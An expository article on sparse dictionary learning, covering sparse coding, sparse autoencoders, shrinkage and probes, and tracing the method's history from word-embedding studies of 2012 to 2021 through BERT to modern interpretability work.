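# Sparse dictionary learning, from word embeddings to sparse autoencoders, and whether the 2025 verdict against it was premature

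## What a sparse dictionary is and how it is learned

Sparse dictionary learning takes a large collection of vectors and learns a set of directions, called a dictionary, such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates each vector. The method was developed in signal processing and vision research, mainly to describe images. Researchers applied it to word embeddings from 2012 and, by 2021, to the internal vectors of language models. The sparse autoencoder, a version they adopted from 2022, was for a time the main tool of interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that dictionaries had done worse than simpler methods on a practical task, and moved its effort elsewhere. Whether that verdict was premature depends partly on what the method computes and what it leaves out.

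A word embedding is a vector (a list of numbers, usually a few hundred) that represents a word. Programs such as word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) compute embeddings from large bodies of text, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. A language model computes comparable vectors as it runs. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector it computes for a token at a given layer. In Pythia-70M, a small open model common in early work, an activation has 512 coordinates.

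A single coordinate usually doesn't stand for anything recognizable, such as "plural" or "about food". Word2vec learns from inner products (multiply matching coordinates of two vectors and add up the results). Rotating all the vectors together changes every coordinate but leaves every inner product the same, so nothing in the training ties a meaning to any one coordinate. In some parts of a language model, each coordinate is the output of an individual neuron, which gives more reason to hope that it has a single meaning. But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

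Directions look more promising than coordinates. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that when an image network's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball were added together, the sum was close to its vector for a picture of both. The same held for photographs of a dog, a cat and the pair. If the properties of an input add up in this way, its vector is a sum of directions, and the task is to find those directions.

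### The dictionary model

Write x for a vector with n coordinates, and d₁, …, dₘ for the directions in the dictionary, each of length 1. The model is

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

with two conditions: m is larger than n, and most of the coefficients aⱼ are zero. Each dⱼ is an atom, and the list of coefficients for one vector is its code. Many versions also add a fixed offset, the same for every vector. Papers on sparse autoencoders often call an atom a "latent" or a "feature". The second name invites confusion, because "feature" also means a direction that the language model itself uses to represent something, whether or not any dictionary has found it. Only that second sense of "feature" applies below.

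The older reason to have more atoms than dimensions is that a larger dictionary can describe each input with fewer atoms. In *K-SVD*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) learned 441 atoms for image patches of 64 pixels and described each patch with at most ten of them. A newer reason is the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

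When a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, a vector generally has infinitely many exact codes, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. For example, suppose a two-dimensional dictionary has three atoms, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The vector x = (1.2, 1.6) equals 2d₃, but it also equals 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂, and any weighted average of these two codes also rebuilds x exactly.

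Three quantities describe how good a code is. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and the rebuilt vector, which is zero for all of these codes. The L0 count is the number of nonzero coefficients, which is 1 for the third atom alone and 2 for the first pair. For a whole dictionary, researchers report the average L0 over many vectors. Minimising L0 directly is impractical because finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The usual substitute is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which is far easier to minimise. In the example, L1 favours the same code as L0, because the penalty is 2 for the third atom and 2.8 for the first pair.

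The L1 penalty is also why the atoms have a fixed length. Otherwise, a learning algorithm could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*).

### Two ways to find the code

The older way, sparse coding, solves a separate optimisation problem for every vector: find the coefficients that minimise

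‖x − (a₁d₁ + … + aₘdₘ)‖² + λ(|a₁| + … + |aₘ|)

where the number λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. To learn the dictionary as well, the algorithm alternates. It holds the atoms fixed and finds the codes, then uses the codes to improve the atoms, and repeats.

K-SVD, the algorithm of Aharon and colleagues, works this way but caps the number of nonzero coefficients instead of using the L1 penalty. Its coding step can be greedy, which means it picks the atom with the largest inner product with x, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. In the example, the third atom has the largest inner product, 2.0, and subtracting its contribution leaves nothing, so coding finishes in one step. The update step then takes each atom in turn, collects the vectors whose codes include that atom, computes the error they would have without it, and replaces the atom and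 its coefficients with the pair that best fits that error.

Iterative shrinkage is the standard method for finding the coefficients with the L1 penalty. Each round adjusts the coefficients to reduce the reconstruction error, then moves them all towards zero by a fixed amount and sets to zero any that would cross it. *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* (Beck and Teboulle, 2009) introduced a faster version, FISTA, which starts each round from a point computed from the two previous rounds. After k rounds, the remaining gap to the minimum of the objective shrinks in proportion to 1/k² instead of 1/k.

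In the example, with λ = 0.2, a step size of ¼ and all coefficients starting at zero, the first round of the plain method gives (0.55, 0.75, 0.95), with all three atoms switched on. Each later round adjusts the coefficients for what the other atoms already explain, so the first two shrink toward zero and the third grows. After about a hundred rounds, the code is close to its final value of (0, 0, 1.9).

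A hundred rounds for one vector is a lot when there are billions of vectors. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, replaces the search with a small network, the encoder, that predicts the code in one pass:

a = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The columns of the matrix W_dec are the atoms, b_dec is the fixed offset, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets together, by gradient descent over a large set of activations, to minimise

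‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|a₁| + … + |aₘ|)

which is the objective of sparse coding again, except that the code must now come out of the encoder. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the choice of λ as a balance: a high value gives short codes but loses information, and a low value rebuilds the activation well from codes too crowded to interpret.

In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the rows of the encoder are the atoms themselves, so the encoder takes the inner product of x with each atom, adds an offset (the bias) and applies ReLU. For x = (1.2, 1.6) and no bias, the inner products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. All are positive, so all three atoms are used, and the rebuilt vector is (2.4, 3.2), twice x. A bias of −1.7 on every atom changes the three numbers to −0.5, −0.1 and 0.3. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, which correctly leaves only the third atom,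 but its coefficient is now 0.3 instead of 2.

| How the code was found | Code | L0 | L1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third atom alone | (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| First two atoms | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 2 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Sparse coding, λ = 0.2 | (0, 0, 1.9) | 1 | 1.9 | 0.01 |
| Encoder, no bias | (1.2, 1.6, 2) | 3 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Encoder, bias −1.7 | (0, 0, 0.3) | 1 | 0.3 | 2.89 |

The bias also works only for a narrow range of vector lengths. If the vector is 1.5 times the third atom, the encoder activates no atoms. If it is 3 times the third atom, the inner products are 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0, and all three atoms are active again.

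In most SAEs, the encoder rows can differ from the atoms, which helps only partly. Since d₃ is 0.6 of d₁ plus 0.8 of d₂, any row that responds to d₃ must respond at least 71% as strongly to d₁ or d₂. Only a bias can suppress this false response, and the same bias suppresses the correct response when d₃ is present but weak. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. When vectors mix two or more atoms from a set larger than the number of dimensions, an encoder with one linear map and one fixed nonlinearity cannot recover all the codes, even where sparse recovery theory shows that a better method could.

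Bricken and colleagues knew of the stronger methods and tried several. They chose the SAE partly for scale, since they wanted to train on 8 billion activations. They also worried that an iterative method might be too strong. It could extract structure from the activations that the language model cannot access, because the model has no such search procedure. An encoder built much like one of the model's own layers should be limited in roughly the way the model is. The worry is reasonable, but it does not show that the encoder makes the same mistakes as the model. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) take the opposite side in *Beyond SAEs*. They hypothesize that updating the atoms from poor codes is part of why dictionaries differ from one training run to the next, and they went back to FISTA for every vector.

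### Shrinkage

The fall from 2 to 0.3 is an extreme case of shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of coefficients. Shrinkage has two sources in an SAE, and one is the shape of the encoder. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explains that in a ReLU with a bias, the same threshold determines whether an atom is on and serves as the zero point for measuring how strongly. Raising the threshold to keep out false responses therefore lowers every true response by the same amount. Multiplying the results by a constant can correct the average, but it makes strong responses too high and leaves weak ones too low.

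The other source is the L1 penalty, which would remain even with a perfect encoder. Suppose one feature is present at strength g and one atom points exactly along it. The loss for coefficient a is (a − g)² + λa, and setting its derivative to zero gives a = g − λ/2. The best coefficient is therefore too small by a constant λ/2, and a feature weaker than that gets a coefficient of zero. With g = 1 and λ = 1, the SAE reconstructs the feature at half its strength. Statisticians have long known this effect from the Lasso, which is regression with an L1 penalty.

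Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, looked for this shrinkage in Pythia-70M. In every layer but the last, the rebuilt activations were on average less than 90% as long as the originals. Other encoder errors can also shorten activations, so a cleaner test of the penalty's effect is to keep the chosen atoms, drop the penalty and refit only the coefficients. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran this test on a small artificial network with known features. Refitting raised the coefficients of an SAE with an L1 penalty by 22.5% on average, but left those of a TopK SAE, which has no penalty and keeps only the k largest responses, almost unchanged.

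TopK and the Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues are two common remedies for shrinkage. The Gated SAE calculates separately whether an atom is active and how much of it there is, and applies the penalty only to the first calculation. In the two-dimensional example, a gate at 1.7 followed by the full inner product would return the correct code, (0, 0, 2). On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active atoms for comparable accuracy. Shrinkage is therefore a fault of particular designs, but the encoder still has trouble picking the right atoms because both remedies choose them in a single pass.

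### Probes, steering and two questions

The main alternative to a dictionary is the linear probe. To build one, a researcher collects activations, labels each by whether a chosen property (such as a harmful request) is present, and fits a direction w and an offset b so that w·x + b is high when the property is present and low otherwise. Learning a dictionary requires no labels and produces thousands of atoms instead of a direction for one property, but someone then has to work out what the atoms mean. To compare how well a dictionary and a probe detect a property, a researcher can use one atom's coefficient as the score or fit a small classifier to the coefficients of several atoms.

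Detectors often do well on data that resemble their training data and fail on other data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test checks for this by using a different kind of data. For example, a probe fitted to plainly worded English requests might be tested on requests in another language or requests hidden inside a story. Good performance on such a test suggests that the detector has learned the property itself rather than an incidental feature of the training examples.

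The usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, which makes comparison easy, but a high AUROC does not guarantee few false alarms at the threshold an operator would choose.

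To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to its activations while it runs and watches how the output changes. The direction can be an atom, a probe's w, or something simpler, like the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. Cunningham and colleagues made a related edit with several atoms at once. They ran a model on a sentence in which Alice gives a snack to Bob, replaced the coefficients of selected atoms with those from the same sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob, and measured how far the model's prediction moved towards its prediction for the Vanessa sentence.

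Two questions recur in this subject. The first is whether the atoms are features the model itself uses. Bricken and colleagues asked in 2023 whether models are in some sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and they did not take a side. A low reconstruction error and a short code cannot answer this question. Suppose a model uses d₁ and d₂ as separate features, and they often occur together in the proportion 3 to 4. The L1 penalty is still lower with the single atom d₃ (2 instead of 2.8), so training can produce an atom for the combination even though the model does not treat the combination as a unit.

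The second question is whether the atoms are useful, meaning that they help someone do a task better than a baseline (a simpler method, such as a probe) would. The two questions can have different answers. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that a sparse and interpretable decomposition could be worth having even if superposition is a false account of neural networks. Conversely, a dictionary of the model's true features could still perform worse than a probe on any property for which labels are easy to get.

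## Dictionary learning on word embeddings, 2012 to 2021

Researchers first applied sparse dictionaries to words to make word vectors readable. In *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) factorised a table of how often words occur together into atoms and sparse coefficients, and required the coefficients to be non-negative. This requirement mirrors how people describe things, by the features they have rather than the ones they lack. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, give the example of Pittsburgh, which people describe by its bridges and weather, not by its lack of a Statue of Liberty.

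Murphy and colleagues used the word-intrusion test, which other researchers had devised in 2009 for topic models, to check whether people could interpret the result. A judge sees five words in random order, four of which have the highest coefficients on one atom. The fifth, the intruder, ranks in the bottom half for that atom and, in most versions, near the top for another, so that it doesn't stand out merely as an unusual word. A judge who can spot the intruder has presumably seen what the other four share. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. One set from 2015 is "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", and the intruder is "identity".

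### Longer vectors and better classifiers

In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) learned sparse codes from finished embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, so they did not need the text those embeddings were trained on. They minimised the usual sparse coding objective with an L1 penalty, plus a small penalty that kept the atoms' lengths near 1. For 300-dimensional vectors, they learned 3,000 atoms. For GloVe, 91% of the code entries were zero, but that still left about 270 nonzero entries per word, nearly as many as the 300 coordinates they replaced.

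Three judges found the intruder 71% of the time with the sparse vectors and 57% of the time with the original ones. The test covered only the 25 coordinates of each embedding that varied most across the vocabulary, so it sampled the most prominent atoms.

Faruqui and colleagues also tested the codes on language tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, sorting questions by the kind of answer they expect, and telling posts about baseball from posts about hockey. They represented each text by the average of its words' codes and fitted a logistic regression to these averages. Over seven tasks and four embeddings, the codes beat the original vectors by 4.2 points on average. The gain was 1.4 points for word2vec and 6.7 for a set of vectors with only 48 dimensions.

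In 2015, a classifier trained on dictionary codes beat a logistic regression on the original vectors, which is close to the linear-probe baseline that dictionaries later had difficulty beating. But the comparison favoured the codes. They gave the classifier at least ten times as many inputs, each a nonlinear function of the original vector, so a linear classifier could draw boundaries that it couldn't draw with the original vectors. Neither of the two alternative transformations that Faruqui and colleagues tried controlled for this, because both kept the original length. Average performance on GloVe also rose steadily as the dictionary grew from two to ten times the original length.

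A later experiment supports that explanation. In *Word Equations* (2020), Templeton, who later co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the vectors of 3,000 common words as atoms, plus a few directions for grammar, instead of learning the atoms. With about 127 nonzero entries per word, logistic regression on the codes classified 87.5% of film reviews correctly, against 85.4% for the original vectors and 85.1% for vectors rebuilt from the codes. On question types, the figures were 86.2%, 84.2% and 81.4%, in the same order. A code computed from a word's vector cannot hold more information about the word than the vector does. The gain must therefore come from the form in which the classifier receives the information, and it disappears when the codes are converted back to 300-dimensional vectors. This helps someone who wants a simple classifier, but it is not evidence that the atoms are the true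 parts of a word's meaning.

### Why a word's vector is a sum

None of this explains why a word's vector should be a sum of a few parts. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, preprint 2016, journal version 2018) gave a derivation for words with several senses.

They began with a simple model of how text is generated. Each window of n words has a topic vector c, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Each word w appears in the window with probability proportional to exp(c·v_w), where v_w is the word's vector, so words whose vectors point the same way as c are more likely to appear.

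One can estimate the topic from a single word or from the whole window. Under the model, the two estimates are

E[c | w] ≈ (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v_w

E[c | w₁, …, wₙ] ≈ (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ (v₁ + … + vₙ)

where I is the identity matrix. The approximation needs the word vectors to be spread fairly evenly over all directions. If we average the second estimate over every window that contains w, we must get the first. Write u_w for the average, over all those windows, of the mean vector of the words in the window. Setting the two sides equal and rearranging gives

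v_w ≈ A u_w, with A = n(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹

Because the matrix A is the same for every word, a word's vector is a fixed linear function of the average of its contexts, even though word2vec and GloVe compute it nonlinearly.

The rest is arithmetic. Suppose a word occurs 700 times in one sense and 300 times in another, and let u₁ and u₂ be the average contexts of the two senses. The average over all 1,000 windows is

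u_w = (700u₁ + 300u₂) / 1000 = 0.7u₁ + 0.3u₂

and because A is linear,

v_w ≈ A u_w = 0.7 A u₁ + 0.3 A u₂ ≈ 0.7v₁ + 0.3v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the vectors the senses would have if someone had labelled every occurrence of the word by sense and trained each sense as a separate word. Each weight is that sense's share of the word's occurrences, so a sense that accounts for 2% of them gets a weight of 0.02 and will be hard to tell from noise.

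Any way of sorting the 1,000 occurrences into two piles, whether by sense, decade or author, gives a weighted sum of the same form. The theorem therefore shows that the vector is a sum, but it does not single out one set of parts as the right one.

Arora and colleagues tested the first step by estimating A from two thirds of the vocabulary and predicting the GloVe vectors of the remaining third from their contexts. The average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was about 0.95 with A and about 0.58 without it. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

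For the second step, they made artificial words with two known senses by picking random pairs of words and replacing every occurrence of either with one new token. They then trained a vector for each new token while holding the vectors of the untouched words fixed. With GloVe, the cosine between the trained vector and the predicted weighted sum was 0.91 for both 10 and 1,000 pairs. It fell to 0.77 for 30,000 pairs, when artificial words had replaced about 90% of the vocabulary. Their own embedding method did less well, with cosines of 0.90, 0.72 and 0.75 for the same numbers of pairs. Two random directions in 300 dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the prediction is clearly informative, but even for GloVe with 10 pairs the average squared error was 29% of the predicted vector's squared length.

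Real senses are harder to test because nobody has labelled every occurrence of a word. Arora and colleagues instead built a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, a database of English word senses. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the word's vector and the subspace spanned by its sense vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums. The average was 0.72 for GloVe, 0.73 for word2vec and 0.76 for their own embeddings. A random vector would have a cosine of about 0.1 with a subspace spanned by three others, but this is a weak baseline. Word vectors share some common directions, and example sentences usually contain the word itself, which may explain some of the closeness. Comparing each word with the senses of an unrelated word would have been a stricter test.

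### From the sum to the senses

Infinitely many weighted sums give the vector of "tie", so the vector alone doesn't determine the terms. A dictionary narrows the choice by building all words from a shared set of vectors, called atoms. An atom used for "shoe", "jacket" and "tie" will probably point towards clothing. Arora and colleagues ran K-SVD on 300-dimensional word vectors trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, allowing about 2,000 atoms in all and at most five per word.

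They settled on five atoms per word by experiment and explained why a higher limit works less well. The atoms in a word's code tend to point in quite different directions, so the squares of the coefficients add up to roughly the squared length of the word's vector. If more atoms are allowed, some coefficients must be small, and the algorithm starts to add atoms that don't match any sense of the word.

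Arora and colleagues chose a dictionary size of 2,000 atoms by restarting the algorithm from different random values. A large fraction of the atoms from one run had a very close counterpart in another, and merging two dictionaries and removing the duplicates gave a dictionary about as large as either one. If 2,000 had been far too few, different runs could have found different atoms, and the merged dictionary would have been larger. This was an early form of the seed consistency check that researchers now apply to SAEs, but Arora and colleagues gave no figure for the overlap, so we can't compare it directly with modern results. They also discarded about 100 atoms that either had no nearby words or appeared in the representations of a great many words.

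For "tie", the five atoms had these nearest words:

| Nearest words | Apparent sense |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | the garment |
| season, teams, winning | sport in general |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | a drawn match |
| wires, cables, wiring | fastening, perhaps, or electrical cable |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | none |

The fifth atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues note that the last one or two atoms are often mistakes. Two of the atoms cover the same sporting sense. The atoms correspond to topics more than to senses, which is unavoidable because there are only 2,000 atoms and English has many more word senses than that.

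A test modeled on a police lineup measured how well the method worked across many words. It used 200 words with 704 senses in WordNet, an average of 3.5 per word, and described each sense with eight related words. The algorithm received a word and 20 of these descriptions, and had to pick out the ones that belonged to that word. When it picked four, about 2.6 were correct on average. Its precision (the share of its picks that were right) was 65%, and its recall (the share of the true senses it found) was 75%. Graduate students who were not native speakers but had used English for 7 to 10 years did about as well. The 2012 method of Murphy and colleagues scored 25 percentage points lower on precision and 28 lower on recall.

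The algorithm scored each description using both an atom and the word's own vector, because the atoms alone were too coarse. The result doesn't isolate what the dictionary contributed. On another task, judging how similar two words are in context, the method's correlation with human ratings was 0.652, compared with 0.622 for plain word2vec vectors and 0.657 for an older system that trained a separate vector for each sense.

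Five atoms per word make a readable summary but probably leave a lot out. Templeton measured the loss on word analogies ("man" is to "king" as "woman" is to what?). The original vectors were right 88% of the time. Vectors rebuilt from codes with about 127 nonzero entries were right 83% of the time, and those rebuilt from codes with about 20 were right 33% of the time. Templeton used existing word vectors as atoms, and learned atoms would lose somewhat less.

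### A sparse autoencoder in 2017

SPINE, the network that Subramanian and colleagues trained on word vectors, has the same form as the SAEs of 2023, with two main differences. Its ReLU stops at 1, so every coefficient lies between 0 and 1, and its training loss does not use L1. The loss is the sum of three terms:

- the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over the words;
- for each atom h, max(0, ρₕ − 0.15)², where ρₕ is the atom's average coefficient over the vocabulary;
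- the sum over atoms of aₕ(1 − aₕ), where aₕ is the atom's coefficient for a given word, again averaged over the words.

The second term limits how much the vocabulary uses each atom on average. An atom could satisfy it with a coefficient of 0.15 on every word, which would not be sparse. The third term penalizes this by adding about 0.13 to the loss for each coefficient of 0.15 and nothing for coefficients of exactly 0 or 1. Both terms are zero when an atom is fully on for at most 15% of words and off for the rest. With 1,000 atoms, that allows roughly 150 active atoms per word.

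Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty, which makes the loss nearly the same as that of later SAEs, but rejected it. To get atoms as coherent, by an automatic measure, as those from their own loss, they had to set the penalty so high that reconstruction suffered. They also pointed out that an L1 penalty does not distinguish between leaving some atoms unused and using all of them evenly. With two atoms and half of all coefficients at zero, the penalty is the same whether each atom is active for half the words or one is active for every word and the other for none.

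The intrusion test used 300 randomly chosen coordinates from each set of vectors and took the majority answer of three paid annotators. On GloVe, the original coordinates scored 22.97%, barely above guessing, the 2015 method scored 28.18% and SPINE scored 68.35%. The autoencoder's large lead over sparse coding does not fit well with the scores that others obtained for the same 2015 method.

| Test run by | Vectors | Atoms learned | Original vectors | 2015 method | SPINE |
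|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | four embeddings | 500 to 3,000 | 57% | 71% | |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | 1,000 | 22.97% | 28.18% | 68.35% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | 1,000 | 26.08% | 41.75% | 74.83% |
| Templeton | fastText | 3,000 | 31% | 77% | |

The 71% in the first row comes from the highest-variance coordinates, which are probably the easiest to read. The choice of coordinates can't explain the 77% in the last row, because Templeton drew them at random. The most likely cause is dictionary size. Subramanian and colleagues gave both methods 1,000 atoms for fairness, although the 2015 method had worked best on GloVe with 3,000. Templeton also used different vectors, a somewhat weaker penalty and an easier kind of intruder, so the two tests are not strictly comparable. Still, the 40-point gap disappears under another reasonable set-up, so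 it is weak evidence about whether encoders or sparse coding produce more readable atoms.

Results on ordinary tasks were also mixed. The scores below are percentages correct, except for the last row, which is the correlation with human similarity ratings multiplied by 100.

| Task | GloVe | 2015 method | SPINE | word2vec | 2015 method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 71.37 | 71.83 | 72.44 | 73.50 | 74.01 | 72.71 |
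| Question types | 82.80 | 89.20 | 88.20 | 88.40 | 91.80 | 92.40 |
| Sports posts | 95.47 | 95.60 | 96.23 | 92.83 | 95.60 | 93.96 |
| Religion posts | 79.35 | 81.72 | 83.40 | 83.12 | 84.79 | 82.56 |
| Computer posts | 71.68 | 77.86 | 77.47 | 72.71 | 81.46 | 74.38 |
| Noun phrases | 73.11 | 70.28 | 74.85 | 78.13 | 72.19 | 75.41 |
| Word similarity | 66.82 | 66.77 | 64.77 | 68.42 | 63.73 | 62.79 |

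SPINE beat the original vectors on six of seven tasks with GloVe, but on only three with word2vec. Several margins are small, such as the gain on sports posts with GloVe, which is six documents out of 796. With word2vec, the 2015 method beat SPINE on five of seven tasks, even though judges had found its atoms much harder to read.

In SPINE, too, interpretability and usefulness diverged when the dictionary had 2,000 or more atoms. The atoms became easier to interpret, but performance on the tasks fell severely. Subramanian and colleagues describe the limiting case, a dictionary with one atom for every word in the vocabulary. Each atom would be perfectly interpretable, but the codes would no longer show that "cat" and "dog" have anything in common. A high intrusion score is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary is useful.

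### Adding and subtracting atoms

Zhang, Chen and colleagues returned to sparse coding in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019), learning 1,000 atoms for 300-dimensional vectors. They used FISTA to find non-negative coefficients and named each atom after the words with the largest coefficients for it. They could not interpret a little under 10% of the atoms. The code for "apple" contained atoms for mobile technology, fruit, desserts and living things. Yun, Chen and colleagues later quoted a version of this code in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), with weights of 0.22 for the technology atom, 0.16 for the fruit atom and 0.42 for a remainder labelled "other".

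Zhang and colleagues also edited word vectors by adding or subtracting atoms, a forerunner of steering. Adding 4 times the "female" atom to the vector for "king" gave a vector whose nearest word was "queen". The atoms had length 1 and the word vectors about 7.2. "Hospital" plus the "vehicle" atom gave "ambulance", and "kindle" minus the "book" atom gave "ipad". They listed eight such edits but did not report a success rate, so it is unclear how often an edit fails.

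Zhang and colleagues did report accuracy on analogies. The standard method answers "A is to B as C is to what?" by taking the word nearest to B − A + C. Their method also requires the answer to score higher on a relevant group of atoms than the words on the other side of the analogy. For questions about men and women, it must score higher on "female" than the male words do. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 78.0% for GloVe and from 74.4% to 75.9% for fastText. But this requirement supplies the relation being tested, whereas the standard method uses only the three given words. A fairer baseline would also have used that information, for example through a "female" direction fitted to labelled words.

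Their most promising results were ones they hadn't looked for. The code for "king" contained an atom for bedding when the GloVe vectors were trained on a general crawl of the web, where "king" is often a mattress size, but not when they were trained on Wikipedia. In fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, "sing" scored unusually high on an atom for the present tense, apparently because it ends in "ing". A probe could have confirmed either result, but only if someone had already thought to test for it.

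### From words to BERT

Yun and colleagues moved the method from word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, to BERT, a 2018 language model whose activations depend on context. They objected that probes can only verify structure the researcher already expects. They again used non-negative sparse coding and FISTA, this time on 768-dimensional activations from a 12-layer BERT model.

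Yun and colleagues learned one dictionary for all the layers together. In BERT, each layer adds the results of its computations to its input vector, so information added at an early layer can persist in later ones. With a shared dictionary, a researcher can follow a single atom through the network. For each atom, Yun and colleagues plotted the average of the 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer, and the curves were smooth. Some atoms peaked early and faded, mostly those corresponding to particular senses of words, while others grew slowly and peaked late, corresponding to patterns across a phrase or a longer passage.

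Atom 30 belonged to the first kind. At the input, its coefficient was highest for the word "left" in every sense, including left wings and left hands. By layer 4, the highest coefficients were all for the verb, as in "the employees left". Yun and colleagues tested this on sentences containing "left" from the Brown corpus, in which people have marked every word's part of speech. They used atom 30's coefficient at layer 4 to predict whether "left" was a verb. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech and 94.1 for an older tagger.

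Atom 30, learned without supervision, thus matched a tagger trained for the job, but only on the word "left", which Yun and colleagues tested because the atom's top examples already looked clean. They did not report how many other ambiguous words have an atom this good. The comparison was also uneven, since the tagger has to label every word, while the logistic regression on atom 30 only had to set a threshold for "left". They also left out the most relevant baseline, a linear probe on the same layer-4 activations. A stronger test would take a few hundred ambiguous words, choose an atom for each by a fixed rule using half the sentences, and compare that atom with a probe on the other half.

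For most other atoms, the evidence was the share of the top 200 examples that fitted a description. For an atom described as unit conversions in brackets, as in "56 inches (140 cm)", the share was zero at layers 4 and 6, 64.5% at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. These figures cover only the examples an atom responds to most strongly, so they don't show whether its weaker responses fit the description or how often it misses the pattern.

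Yun and colleagues described atom 35 as a run of consecutive adjectives and wrote sentences to test that description. The original example, a review calling an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs", had a coefficient of 9.5, and an unrelated sentence had zero. They took the results as confirmation, but the atom may have more to do with the language of reviewers than with adjectives in a row. Replacing the enthusiastic adjectives with neutral ones such as "natural" and "electronic" lowered the coefficient to 6.2, although the run was intact. Deleting most of the run, leaving "full of thrilling and sometimes downright silly songs", lowered it only to 7.8.

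Yun and colleagues presented the work at a workshop in June 2021. They had not tested whether changing an atom's coefficient inside BERT would change the model's output, so it remained unknown whether BERT used atom 30.

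## Why the early work was little used and how it returned as sparse autoencoders

When Yun and colleagues presented their dictionary for BERT in June 2021, few people were using dictionaries to study language models. Three years later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all training them on large models, with up to tens of millions of atoms. The evidence that the field had neglected the early work differs depending on whether neglect means few citations, few follow-ups or no use by people studying AI safety.

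### Whether researchers neglected it

Later researchers did cite the early papers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), whose *Toy Models of Superposition* revived the subject at Anthropic, call Arora and colleagues' work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that they know of. Bricken and colleagues credit Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian, Zhang and Yun. Among later papers, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) cites Faruqui's paper, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites SPINE and Yun's, and *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) cites Arora's. These reference lists are more informative than a raw citation count, because many people who cite a paper on word senses have no interest in dictionary learning.

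Other accounts begin the history later. Cunningham and colleagues cite Yun's paper but none of the papers on word embeddings. The introduction to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) credits the method to four works, the oldest from 2022. A Stanford AI Lab post says that Bricken and colleagues first proposed dictionary learning for this problem in 2023, but Yun and colleagues had published their BERT dictionary two years earlier.

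Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) offer a reason the early work was little used in *Mechanistic?*, a history of mechanistic interpretability. The field, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations, began in computer vision. Its researchers moved to language models without engaging with natural language processing researchers who already had similar aims. Popular tutorials still often begin their literature reviews in 2021 or 2022.

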